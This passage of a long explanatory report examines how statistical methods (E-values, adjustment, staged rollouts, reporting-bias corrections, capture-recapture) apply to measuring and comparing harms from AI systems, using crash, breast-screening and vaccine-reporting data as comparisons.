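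The Autopilot figures show why the second link matters. The raw ratio of 0.57 has an E-value of 2.9. Driving off the freeway only doubles the risk of a crash, but it explains most of the gap because it makes up 70 per cent of manual miles and 7 per cent of Autopilot miles, a tenfold difference.

A value of 3.41 is more reassuring in crash studies than in studies of chatbots and self-harm. Few things about a driver multiply the risk of injury by that much once a crash has happened, but an existing crisis could easily multiply a chatbot user's risk of self-harm by far more (in the example of systems A and B, distress multiplies it by 50 for A and 30 for B). If a study found twice as much self-harm among one chatbot's users but had no good measure of their earlier distress, it would be weak evidence against the chatbot.

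The E-value covers only confounding. It doesn't allow for unrecorded harms, miscounted conversations, or a mistaken adjustment for something like conversation length. It doesn't account for chance either, although analysts can also calculate it for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. If the interval includes 1, as it does for systems A and B, the E-value for the interval is 1, because no confounder is needed to explain the result.

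### Adjusted and randomised evidence on breast screening

The best check on an adjusted estimate is an experiment that randomly assigns who gets the system. Breast screening with AI has both large randomized studies and large studies that use adjustment, but they mainly measure cancers found, with harms as a secondary outcome.

The German study, PRAIM, was observational. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, and each could choose for every examination whether to use the AI software Vara MG. The software labels some examinations as normal, and it raises an alert if a radiologist marks as normal an examination it has rated highly suspicious. The AI group consists of examinations where at least one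 of the two radiologists used the software.

The radiologists' choices weren't random. The software had rated 59.4 per cent of the examinations in the AI group as normal, against 53.3 per cent in the control group. The AI group therefore had a larger share of women who probably didn't have cancer, which would make the AI look worse at finding it. Radiologists also differ in how readily they call women back for more tests, and some used the software much more than others.

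Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for two confounders, the pair of radiologists and the software's own rating. They estimated each examination's probability of being in the AI group, then used *overlap weighting*, which gives the most weight to examinations that could easily have been in either group. An examination that was almost certain to be in the AI group gets little weight there, because the control group has few examinations comparable to it.

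| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | 8% more |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% more |
| Women called back, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | 16% more |
| Women called back, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% fewer |

The adjustment more than doubled the apparent benefit and removed the apparent drawback. The software's rating could legitimately be adjusted for because every woman had one, including those whose radiologists never saw it, and the rating didn't depend on whether the radiologists used it. Adjusting for whether the radiologists met to discuss the case would have been wrong, because the AI's alerts can lead to such meetings.

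As a negative control, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. The difference should have been zero and was 0.8 per cent, but the interval ran from −9.9 to 11.6 per cent, so a bias of 10 per cent would have been hard to detect. This result doesn't justify their conclusion that no confounding remained. The E-value is 1.63 for the main result and only 1.30 for the lower end of its interval, so a fairly modest hidden confounder could matter. The research team included people from Vara, which makes the software.

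The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned women to have their X-rays read with or without AI support. According to Sánchez, among 105,934 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29 per cent (95 per cent interval 9 to 51). The researchers didn't need to list confounders, because random assignment balances the groups on average, even for things that nobody measured.

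The German estimate of 17.6 per cent has an interval from 5.7 to 30.8, so it is compatible with the Swedish result. The raw German figure of 8 per cent is further from the Swedish one, which is some evidence that the adjustment helped. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, lists another non-randomised study that found an increase of 17 per cent.

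But MASAI isn't a direct test of PRAIM, because it used different software in a different way. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how MASAI's program, Transpara, sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The German women had two readers whether or not AI was used. The two studies could agree by chance, if the German estimate is biased but happens to be close to the true effect of the other product. A proper test would randomise the use of Vara MG at the German sites and compare the result with the adjusted estimate.

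MASAI also came closer than PRAIM to measuring harm. More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM's adjusted results were at the earliest stage, before the tumour has invaded surrounding tissue, and some of those might never have made anyone ill. MASAI counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, many of which screening had presumably missed. It found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12 per cent fewer, but the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. Even with random assignment and over 100,000 women, the trial couldn't establish whether AI reduced these cancers, which are much rarer than those found at screening.

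### Updates that change the system for everyone at once

The product may have changed by the time a study like this appears. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on the same Norwegian X-rays. Version 2.1 gave its top risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 per cent for version 1.7. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the shares were almost the same (44.5 and 45.0 per cent). Part of MASAI's result may therefore carry over to the new version, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

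Researchers could run both versions on the same stored images, but they can't replay a chatbot conversation this way, because the person would have responded differently to a different reply. They have to compare harms before and after the update. If everyone gets the update on the same day, a regression can't separate the effect of the version from the effect of the date. For example, if a new model is released in September and harm rises, the cause might be the model, the start of the school year or a wave of new users.

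Even unchanged software can behave differently in a new place or period. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's breast-screening AI on live cases at 12 sites in England, the data differed from those in their earlier tests and they had to reset the system's threshold.

Frequent updates also leave few harms per version. A car model stays much the same for years, yet the Monash researchers still leave out any model with fewer than 20 injured drivers. The AI Incident Database had six relevant cases of self-harm involving individual people in 2025, across all chatbots. That year, ChatGPT alone had at least three versions that responded differently to conversations about self-harm. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 25 per cent fall in harm between two versions with equal use, an analyst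 would need about 220 harms under the old version and 165 under the new one. Pooling several versions gives larger numbers but produces an average that may not describe any of them.

### What staged rollouts could add

A company can separate the effect of a new version from the effect of its release date by giving the update to some users before others. If it picks the first users at random, both versions run in the same weeks with similar users, and the comparison becomes a randomised trial. This also largely removes reverse selection, because distressed people are equally likely to be in either group.

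Hospitals can do this one site at a time in a *stepped-wedge* trial, where sites switch to the new system in random order until all of them have it. Sánchez mentions one in acute stroke care. Suppose several hospitals introduce an AI scribe this way during a busy winter. Harmful errors rise from 50 to 54 per 100,000 appointments at the hospitals that have switched, so someone comparing only before and after would conclude that the scribe raised errors by 8 per cent. But at the hospitals still waiting, errors rise from 50 to 60. The scribe probably reduced errors by about 10 per cent compared with what would have happened without it.

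The largest AI companies have enough users to do this for fairly rare harms. If one in 2,000 conversations about suicide ended in harm, detecting a 25 per cent reduction in that rate would take about 440,000 such conversations with each version. By OpenAI's figures, about 1.3 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning, so the company could have enough conversations within about a week. For a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, detecting the same reduction would take about 220 million conversations with each version.

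The company would have to choose at random who gets the update. If it starts with volunteers or paying customers, differences between the groups will again confound the comparison. It would also have to keep each user on the assigned version and look equally hard for harm in both groups, including harm that becomes visible only after the conversation ends.

A staged rollout compares two versions of one company's product. It can't show whether that product is safer than a competitor's, since no company can assign its users to someone else's chatbot. Outsiders who want to compare companies still have to adjust for differences in users and tasks, and they need the companies' data on both to do it.

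## Which harms become records, for cars and for AI

Even in a perfectly randomised rollout, a company can count only the harms that someone notices and records. Many road crashes also go unrecorded, but researchers know roughly how many are missing from police files, and which kinds. Nobody knows this for AI harms, which go unrecorded for several reasons that hardly apply to crashes.

### How a crash gets into the record

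Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits another car. The collision leaves dents and broken glass, so both drivers know it happened. The law usually requires them to report it, and the innocent driver also has a financial reason to do so, because an insurer will want the details before paying for repairs. The number plates identify both cars.

Some crashes still go unrecorded. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), which estimates crash losses for NHTSA, lists damage thresholds for reporting that reach $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont. Even when someone calls the police, officers may decide that the damage is too small to need a report.

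| United States, 2019 | Estimated total | Missing from police records |
|---|---|---|
| Damage-only crashes | 10.9 million | 59.7% |
| Injury crashes | 3.3 million | 31.9% |
| Fatal crashes | 33,621 | 0% |
| All crashes | 14.2 million | 53.2% |
| People with minor injuries | 3.9 million | 33.9% |
| People with moderate injuries | 427,000 | 27.2% |
| People with serious injuries | 141,000 | 6.3% |
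| People with severe or critical injuries | 26,000 | 0% |

The more severe the injury, the more likely the crash is to be reported. An analyst worried about unreported crashes can therefore count only the most severe ones, but this leaves a smaller sample.

Uneven reporting distorts ratios as well as totals. On these estimates, 23 per cent of all crashes injured or killed someone, but the share in police records is 34 per cent because crashes that hurt no one are more likely to be missing. Treating the police records as complete would overstate the chance that a crash hurts someone by almost half.

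### How researchers counted the missing crashes

Police records leave out unreported crashes, so researchers used other sources to study them. Between late 2009 and mid-2010, a contractor for NHTSA interviewed about 2,300 households where the respondent had been in a crash during the previous year. The interviewers asked whether anyone had told the police or an insurer, what the repairs cost and what injuries people had. According to a summary of NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes*, about 30 per cent of crashes were unreported, compared with 47 per cent in a similar survey in 1981.

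The estimate for 2019 is much higher than 30 per cent, mainly because of the insurance data. Of vehicles damaged in crashes that didn't injure the people inside, drivers in the survey said they had reported 64 per cent to the police and 79 per cent to insurers. But the insurers' files contained significantly more claims than the survey implied. Blincoe and colleagues trusted the insurers' figures, which come from actual claims. They also raised the survey's rate of unreported injuries by half, because the original calculation had left out injured people other than the respondent.

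These figures are rough. The 2019 estimates depend on interviews from a decade earlier. NHTSA had previously used a national health survey to estimate unreported injuries, but dropped it after the health department found a programming error that affected 13 years of data. Still, researchers can check police reports against insurance claims, which exist whether or not the police wrote a report, while most AI harms leave no record at all.

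### Six filters between an AI harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, and create a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the report has to reach the database, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

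A case from 2025 passed all six. An AI weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of crisps as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* takes the case from AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation.

Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unrecorded harm in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. One of those people might be a woman whose bank refuses her a loan without explanation.

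| Filter | The student | The loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Armed police arrive | She knows about the refusal, but not that another address would have changed it |
| Attribution | The software's alert is why the police came | She assumes that her income was too low |
| Recording | The school and the police both have reason to keep records | The bank stores a score and later replaces the system |
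| Disclosure | The student and any witnesses can talk to reporters | Nobody outside the bank sees the scores |
| Capture | The story is dramatic and in English | There is no story to submit |
| Scope | One event, one system, one person harmed | A single refusal may not look like an incident |

Small differences at each filter multiply into large ones. If one kind of harm has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of six filters, 53 per cent of cases reach the database. If another has a 50 per cent chance at each, only 1.6 per cent do. The second kind could be thirty times as common as the first and still have fewer entries.

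Wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match fall in between. An arrest always leaves a record, but the person arrested may not find out that software supplied the lead. The American Civil Liberties Union has documented two US cases a year from 2022 to 2024. Mengesha and colleagues ran their language model over the AI Incident Database and found six for 2022 alone. The model may have included some cases it shouldn't have, but both figures are probably far too low, since they include only cases that reached a court or the press.

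### Victims who don't know that AI was involved

Unlike a pedestrian hit by a car, someone harmed through AI may not know that AI was involved. For example, a person who sends their savings to a stranger after a convincing video call may never learn whether AI generated the face.

Fraud complaints show how much uncertainty this creates. Only about 4,400 (6 per cent) of the investment fraud complaints that the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI, but about 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The number that involved AI could therefore plausibly be 4,400 or fourteen times that, and the victims can't tell which. Most victims never complain. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which only about one in twenty victims of mass-market fraud went to a public authority or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation.

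People harmed by an AI system they didn't use themselves may not know that one was involved. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 499 incidents involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Most of the incidents harmed people who hadn't used the system. The most common cause was malicious use, in 198 incidents, many of which involved deepfakes.

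In 2023, for example, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates, who had never used the app themselves. The images spread through the students' messaging groups. If the students who made them had kept them on their own phones, the girls might never have known.

Li and colleagues point out that students and employees who use AI without permission will try to hide it, so the databases probably greatly undercount problems from this kind of use.

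Even when AI was clearly involved in an incident, the developer is often unknown. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that this is true of more than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023. A database editor told him that when a scam circulates on Facebook, the coverage names Meta but not the tool that made the video. An analyst can't use these entries to compare developers, and if some companies' products are harder to trace than others, those companies will look safer. Hit-and-runs leave a similar gap in crash records, but in most crashes the police can see which vehicles were involved.

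### Harms that build up without an event

The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it should be sudden. Li and colleagues note that the databases are therefore unlikely to include harms that build up over months or years, such as psychological addiction to AI systems, isolation, and the loss of critical thinking through over-reliance. They also looked for harm from AI's heavy use of physical and human resources, and found it in only three of the 499 incidents. We can learn almost nothing from that count about how much energy or water the systems use.

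Slow harms sometimes end in an event, and people record them only then. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes a fourteen-year-old who talked to a character on the platform Character.AI for several months and then died by suicide. Such a relationship can end badly even if no single message breaks a safety rule. This case was recorded because of the death. A teenager who became just as dependent, slept badly and lost touch with friends, but survived, would probably never appear in a database.

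This bias also makes most of the harm seem to happen at the end. An analyst who used such cases to study how chatbots hurt people would see the months of growing dependence only in the few conversations that ended in tragedy.

Crash records, too, leave out slow harms, such as lung damage from exhaust fumes. This causes little confusion, because researchers estimate the effects of air pollution from air measurements and health records, not crash files. But AI incident databases are supposed to cover every kind of harm, so a reader can easily take an empty category to mean that the harm is rare.

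### What journalists and editors notice

Police officers fill in the same crash form whether the make of car is famous or obscure. But an AI incident usually becomes a record only if a journalist finds it interesting enough to write about and a volunteer then submits the article.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined whose harms get recorded, and which kinds. In May 2024, the AIAAIC database had 905 incidents, of which 47 per cent concerned the United States alone. Britain had 59, China 53 and India 21. Americans use a lot of AI, so some of this gap reflects a real difference in harm. But India has about twenty times as many people as Britain, and it is hard to believe that Indians suffer only a third as many AI harms.

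The sources are just as concentrated. The AI Incident Database had 657 incidents at the time, and its eight most common sources were all British or American news outlets, led by the Guardian with 143 reports. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents, and one of them, the editor Daniel Atherton, had submitted 23 per cent. When so few people collect the incidents, the counts can change because one of them takes up a new subject or has less time.

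The contributor base has grown a little since then. By the time of Mengesha and colleagues' study, the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors had come across an article and sent it in. Some also used keyword alerts or translation software to find stories in other languages.

Well-known companies appear most often. Tesla, Facebook and Google together deployed the systems in 103 of the 657 incidents. These companies also have many users, so we can't tell from the counts how much of this is due to fame and how much to use. The 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues studied each had between 1 and 58 news reports attached, so counting reports instead of incidents would measure press interest.

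Press interest also changes over time. Atherton told Booth that recorded incidents have risen partly because the media are scrutinizing AI more closely, while Trout and colleagues suspect that coverage is falling behind as failures become less newsworthy.

The number of harms found also depends on the database. Of the 1,331 incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The researchers removed duplicates, so the smaller databases may contain more of these incidents than their counts show, but someone who relied on only one of them would probably have found far fewer than 1,331.

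Press attention can sometimes make a record more complete. Teoh and colleagues assumed that no fatal crashes were missing from the federal filings on Level 4 cars, because a death would have drawn so much coverage. That assumption is reasonable for a robotaxi that kills someone in the street, but not for a death after a private conversation with a chatbot, which may become news only if the family finds the messages and decides to speak.

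### One entry can stand for one harm or for thousands

A police report lists every vehicle in the crash and usually everyone who was hurt, so an analyst can count crashes, vehicles or people. The AI Incident Database has no field for the number of people harmed, and the estimates from Mengesha and colleagues' language model cover a very wide range.

| Harm and year | Matching entries | Estimated number of harms |
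|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition, 2022 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition, 2024 | 6 | 15 to 71 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, 2025 | 12 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Deepfake investment scams, 2024 | 13 | 13 to 1,101 |
| Deepfake investment scams, 2025 | 21 | 23 to 970,166 |

The number of scam entries rose by about 60 per cent in a year, while the lower estimate of harms rose by 77 per cent and the upper estimate became almost 900 times as large. The number of wrongful arrest entries didn't change, but the estimated harms at least doubled. A trend in harms can therefore depend on one or two entries that describe a general pattern rather than a particular case, as it did for self-harm in 2025.

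The ranges are wide partly because the model's input, by default, is only an entry's title, its short description, and the names of the companies and the people or groups harmed. A better model couldn't recover a number that none of the sources contains.

The OECD's monitor has the opposite problem, in that it can record one harm many times. Mengesha and colleagues cleaned its 77 matching entries on chatbots and self-harm in the United States in 2025 and were left with three individual cases. The monitor processes news in four-day windows, so a later article about the same harm can become a new entry. A death, the lawsuit months afterwards and the settlement a year later could easily become three entries.

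Counting can be difficult even when everyone agrees on the facts. Booth cites an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or about 160,000 a day. An editor could reasonably record this as one incident, while an analyst could reasonably want to count the images or the women and children in them.

### When the company writes the record

The company that runs an AI system often holds the only detailed record of what went wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the databases under-represent failures in design and development because companies have little incentive to publish the problems they find. They traced only 13 of their 499 incidents to a failure of the system's safeguards, though such failures may be common inside the companies.

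Driverless-car filings have a similar weakness, since operators write them and, as Jang found, sometimes leave things out. But police or insurers often have their own record of the same crash.

Medical devices show what happens when companies are legally required to report problems but few other people report them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Hospitals and patients can contribute, but according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, health care facilities submit only about 0.5 per cent of the reports and voluntary reporters about 0.7 per cent. Manufacturers submit nearly all the rest.

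### What device reports capture about medical AI

Manufacturers must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that their devices may have caused, usually within 30 days. The same rule covers any malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. In principle this is much better than a collection of news stories, because manufacturers must report these failures whether or not they are newsworthy.

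In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found that from 2010 to 2023 the system collected 943 reports on 823 AI-enabled devices, or little more than one per device. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and an app-based blood glucose meter, accounted for 63 per cent of the reports.

Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices produced over 98 per cent of the reports, but this seems inconsistent with their own table, in which the four largest product categories account for 82 per cent. By either figure, the reports are heavily concentrated. The researchers warn against concluding that these products are dangerous, since their makers may just report more diligently, and nobody knows how often people used each device.

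The reports also lack details an analyst would need for adjustment. None of the 943 gives the event's location, and about a third have no date. Location is also missing from 90 per cent of reports on other devices, but the omission matters more for AI, because software that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

The categories fit AI poorly as well. Each report must describe a malfunction, an injury or a death, and 91 per cent describe malfunctions. A program that reads chest X-rays may gradually become less accurate as a hospital's patients get older, or may always have been worse for one ethnic group. Nothing has broken, so it is not obvious that this counts as a malfunction. A doctor who sees one missed tumour can't tell that the program misses more than it used to. Someone would have to compare results across hundreds of patients.

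Even the simplest category, death, was unreliable. Only two of the 943 reports describe deaths, and in both reports the text suggests that the death was unrelated to the device.

*From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in health care, cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices in which 16 per cent described actual harm and 4 per cent near misses. The review concludes that such reports can't show how often harm happens. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that the reports are also hard to find, because the standard naming systems for medical devices have no codes for AI.

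*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives some idea of how much the reports miss. Ren, Zheng and colleagues followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, and searched MAUDE and the safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries.

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 |
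| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Only 52 of the 903 devices appeared in MAUDE. Devices with a report were much more likely to be recalled, so the reports are informative about safety. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no report or notice in either source. Manufacturers can recall a faulty device before it hurts anyone, and the researchers may have missed some reports because they searched by product name. Even so, a lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe.

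### What companies must report by law

A few laws now require companies to report AI incidents directly. Mengesha and colleagues describe these duties as narrow and fragmented. The table combines their account with the terms of the laws. It also uses *New York RAISE Act*, an article The Paypers published in November 2026, for the American deadlines and the revenue threshold.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
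|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| What they must report | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental-rights law | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model | Much the same as in California |
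| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Must the reports be public? | No | No | No |

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for those systems by up to 16 months. Article 55 of the Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

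The American thresholds are high. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not qualify under either state's law, unless it also involved a security breach or a loss of control.

Article 73 covers more ordinary harms. If the woman who was refused a loan lived in the EU, her case might well count, because the Act classes credit scoring as high-risk and the refusal could amount to unlawful discrimination. The law helps with disclosure, the fourth filter, but the company can't report discrimination it hasn't noticed, so her case still fails at the first filter.

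Secrecy limits the research value of these reports even more than their narrow scope does. Anyone can download the federal crash filings, which made an independent study of Waymo possible. Reports under the EU's Act go to different authorities, which may investigate individual cases but have no mandate to combine or publish the reports. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. Illinois has since passed a similar law. The researchers don't expect current or forthcoming rules to add much to public incident data.

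## What statistics can do about unequal reporting

Harms missing from an incident database bias a comparison of AI systems only when the missing share is larger for one system than for another.

### How reporting distorts a comparison

The number of harms in a record is the product of exposure, harm rate and reporting probability. Dividing by exposure gives the rate that an analyst would calculate from the record:

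observed rate = true rate × reporting probability

For two systems, A and B, dividing one observed rate by the other gives:

observed A / observed B = (true A / true B) × (reporting probability of A / reporting probability of B)

The last fraction is the *reporting ratio*. Imagine that chatbot A harms 5 people per million conversations and chatbot B harms 10, but A is famous, so 4 per cent of its harms reach the database, compared with 1 per cent of B's. After 100 million conversations each, A has harmed 500 people and B 1,000, but the database has 20 entries for A and 10 for B. The reporting ratio of 4 has turned a true ratio of 0.5 between their harm rates into an apparent ratio of 2.

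More data do not correct this error, and they make the analyst more confident in it. With 20 entries against 10, the 95 per cent interval for the observed ratio runs from about 0.9 to 4.3, so a careful analyst would hesitate. After a billion conversations each, there are 200 entries against 100, and the interval narrows to 1.6 to 2.5.

Vaccine researchers have measured reporting ratios of this size. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of suspected side effects from doctors, manufacturers and the public. In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System*, Miller, McNeil and colleagues divided VAERS reporting rates by the rates other researchers had found in patients' health records. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, VAERS received reports of 13 per cent of cases after seasonal flu vaccine and 76 per cent after the 2009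 pandemic flu vaccine. If both vaccines had caused anaphylaxis at the same rate, the pandemic vaccine would have appeared almost six times as risky in VAERS reports. The researchers suggest that the campaign to promote reporting during the pandemic may explain the high figure.

### When regression removes the bias

On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes a sum:

log(observed rate) = log(true rate) + log(reporting probability)

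A regression models the outcome with a term for the system and terms for the covariates. If the probability that an incident is reported depends only on covariates in the model, their terms absorb the differences in reporting, and unequal reporting does not bias the estimate for the system.

After the pandemic flu vaccine, VAERS received 3.35 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, per million vaccinated men aged 17 to 44 in the US military, and 0.93 per million among civilian men of the same age. Miller and colleagues think the military's reporting policy may explain the difference, though the figures come from only 13 reports. An analyst comparing two vaccines could add military service to the regression, which would compare soldiers with soldiers and civilians with civilians. The coefficient for military service would mix real risk with reporting habits, but the analyst doesn't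 need to separate them to compare the vaccines.

The equivalent for AI might be language. If harms in English are more likely to reach a database, an analyst can compare two chatbots among English speakers only, provided both companies disclose how much of their use is in English.

Regression can't correct for unequal reporting when reporting depends on the system itself. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examines 1,901 AI incidents, finds that incident databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's fame may be part of the reason. The regression's term for a famous system adds together its extra danger and its extra reporting, and the analyst can't tell from the data how much each contributes.

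Adding a measure of fame to the regression, such as the number of news stories about each company, doesn't solve the problem of unequal reporting. With only two systems, the regression can't separate the effect of fame from the difference between the systems. With fifty, it could in principle, but companies also become famous by causing harm, so adjusting for fame would remove some of the real difference in harm.

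### How large the distortion can be

Calculating how much unequal reporting would explain away a result is simpler than calculating an E-value, because a reporting ratio of 2 would fully account for an observed ratio of 2.

Crash researchers can limit how much reporting rates could differ between groups of cars. Scanlon and colleagues note that about a third of injury crashes in the United States go unreported. If the police hear about at least two-thirds of injury crashes in each group being compared, one group's reporting rate can be at most 1 / (2/3), or 1.5, times another's. If one group's reported crash rate is twice another's, its true rate is then at least 1.33 times as high. The national average doesn't guarantee that every group reaches two-thirds, but it limits how far any group can exceed the average, because no group can report more than 100 per cent of its crashes.

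Waymo's result passes this test easily. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 0.19 times the human rate. If police records contain two-thirds of human injury crashes, Waymo would match human drivers only if it reported fewer than 13 per cent of its own, and the law requires it to report all of them.

No such limit is known for AI incidents in general. Mengesha and colleagues estimated 4 million undesired chatbot responses about self-harm for 2025, and the AI Incident Database has 12 matching entries. That ratio isn't a true reporting probability, since many of the responses may have been harmless. But if the average probability is anywhere near that low, the ceiling of 100 per cent puts no practical limit on how much it can differ between chatbots. One chatbot's harms could be 50 times as likely as another's to reach the database, and we couldn't tell from the database.

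### Do trends escape the problem?

The argument for trusting trends more than levels uses the same equation, with two years in place of two systems:

observed rate in 2025 / observed rate in 2024 = (true rate in 2025 / true rate in 2024) × (reporting probability in 2025 / reporting probability in 2024)

If the reporting probability is the same in both years, the last fraction is 1 and the bias cancels. Mengesha and colleagues assume "a fixed measurement protocol", which an analyst can achieve by using the same database, search terms and definitions each year. But the number of stories journalists write and the number of victims who come forward can still change.

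Suppose a chatbot's true harm rate falls by 40 per cent in a year, while news coverage of lawsuits over such harms doubles the probability that each one is reported. The observed rate is then 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times the old one, a 20 per cent rise despite the fall in the true rate.

Drug-safety researchers call the effect of publicity on reporting *notoriety bias*. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in children and adolescents, warns that attention from the media and regulators can increase reports of a known side effect even if it has become no more common. Reporting can also change after an official safety warning. The warning may make patients both safer and more likely to report, which makes it hard to judge from reports whether it worked.

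Fading interest has the opposite effect, and Trout and colleagues suspect that it matters more for the AI Incident Database. Reporting alone could explain the 80 per cent fall in their ratio of incidents to usage only if the average chance of an incident being counted had dropped to a fifth of its former level in two years. That seems a large drop, especially as three of their four incident series don't come from the press, but no one has measured the change.

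Comparing the trends of two systems cancels out the effect of any change in reporting that affects both equally. If chatbot A's observed rate rose by 20 per cent while chatbot B's doubled, A's true rate fell by 40 per cent relative to B's, regardless of how press interest in chatbots as a whole changed. The comparison fails if the publicity was mostly about A, such as after a prominent lawsuit against A's maker.

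### Counting only severe harms

The simplest remedy is to count only outcomes serious enough that nearly all of them are recorded. Scanlon and colleagues suggest counting only crashes in which an airbag fired or the car's speed changed by more than a set amount. The choice of threshold can matter a great deal. They cite a study in which about 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph, and few human drivers would report such a minor crash.

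Severe reactions to vaccines are also more likely to be reported, but reporting varies even among severe reactions. VAERS received reports of 68 per cent of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine, but under 1 per cent of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. For anaphylaxis, which can kill, the probability of a report ranged from 13 to 76 per cent across seven vaccines.

The remedy should work for public AI harms such as robotaxi deaths, but not for suicides after private conversations with a chatbot. Families may be more likely to look for those conversations, and reporters to write about them, if they have heard of the chatbot.

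### Bounds on the unreported cases

An analyst who doesn't know the reporting probabilities may still be able to defend a minimum. If each system's reporting probability is at least L, then:

observed ratio × L ≤ true ratio ≤ observed ratio / L

Srivastava and Sah list bounds of this general type, which the economist Charles Manski developed, among the methods suited to incident databases. Their value depends on L. For an observed ratio of 2:

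| Minimum reporting probability | Range for the true ratio |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds (injury crashes) | 1.33 to 3 |
| 40 per cent | 0.8 to 5 |
| 1 per cent | 0.02 to 200 |

If at least two-thirds of each system's incidents are reported, the analyst can tell which system is more harmful. With a minimum of 40 per cent the answer is uncertain, and with a minimum of 1 per cent the data are almost useless for comparing the systems.

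Crash researchers often use a less formal version. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study that compared automated cars with human drivers three times, using low, medium and high estimates of how many minor human crashes go unreported. If the conclusion is the same each time, it doesn't depend much on the missing crashes. The same method could work for an AI scribe if the hospital regularly checks a sample of notes for errors and so knows roughly what share of errors its staff report. No one has a basis for choosing even the low estimate for a database of news stories.

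### Estimating missing harms from two lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking what share of the next catch is marked. *Capture-recapture* analysis applies the same method to two overlapping lists of cases.

Suppose one database has 60 incidents of some kind, another has 50, and 20 are in both. The second database caught 20 of the first one's 60, or a third. If it catches a third of all incidents, its 50 entries imply 150 in total:

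60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The two databases contain 90 different incidents between them, so an estimated 60 are in neither.

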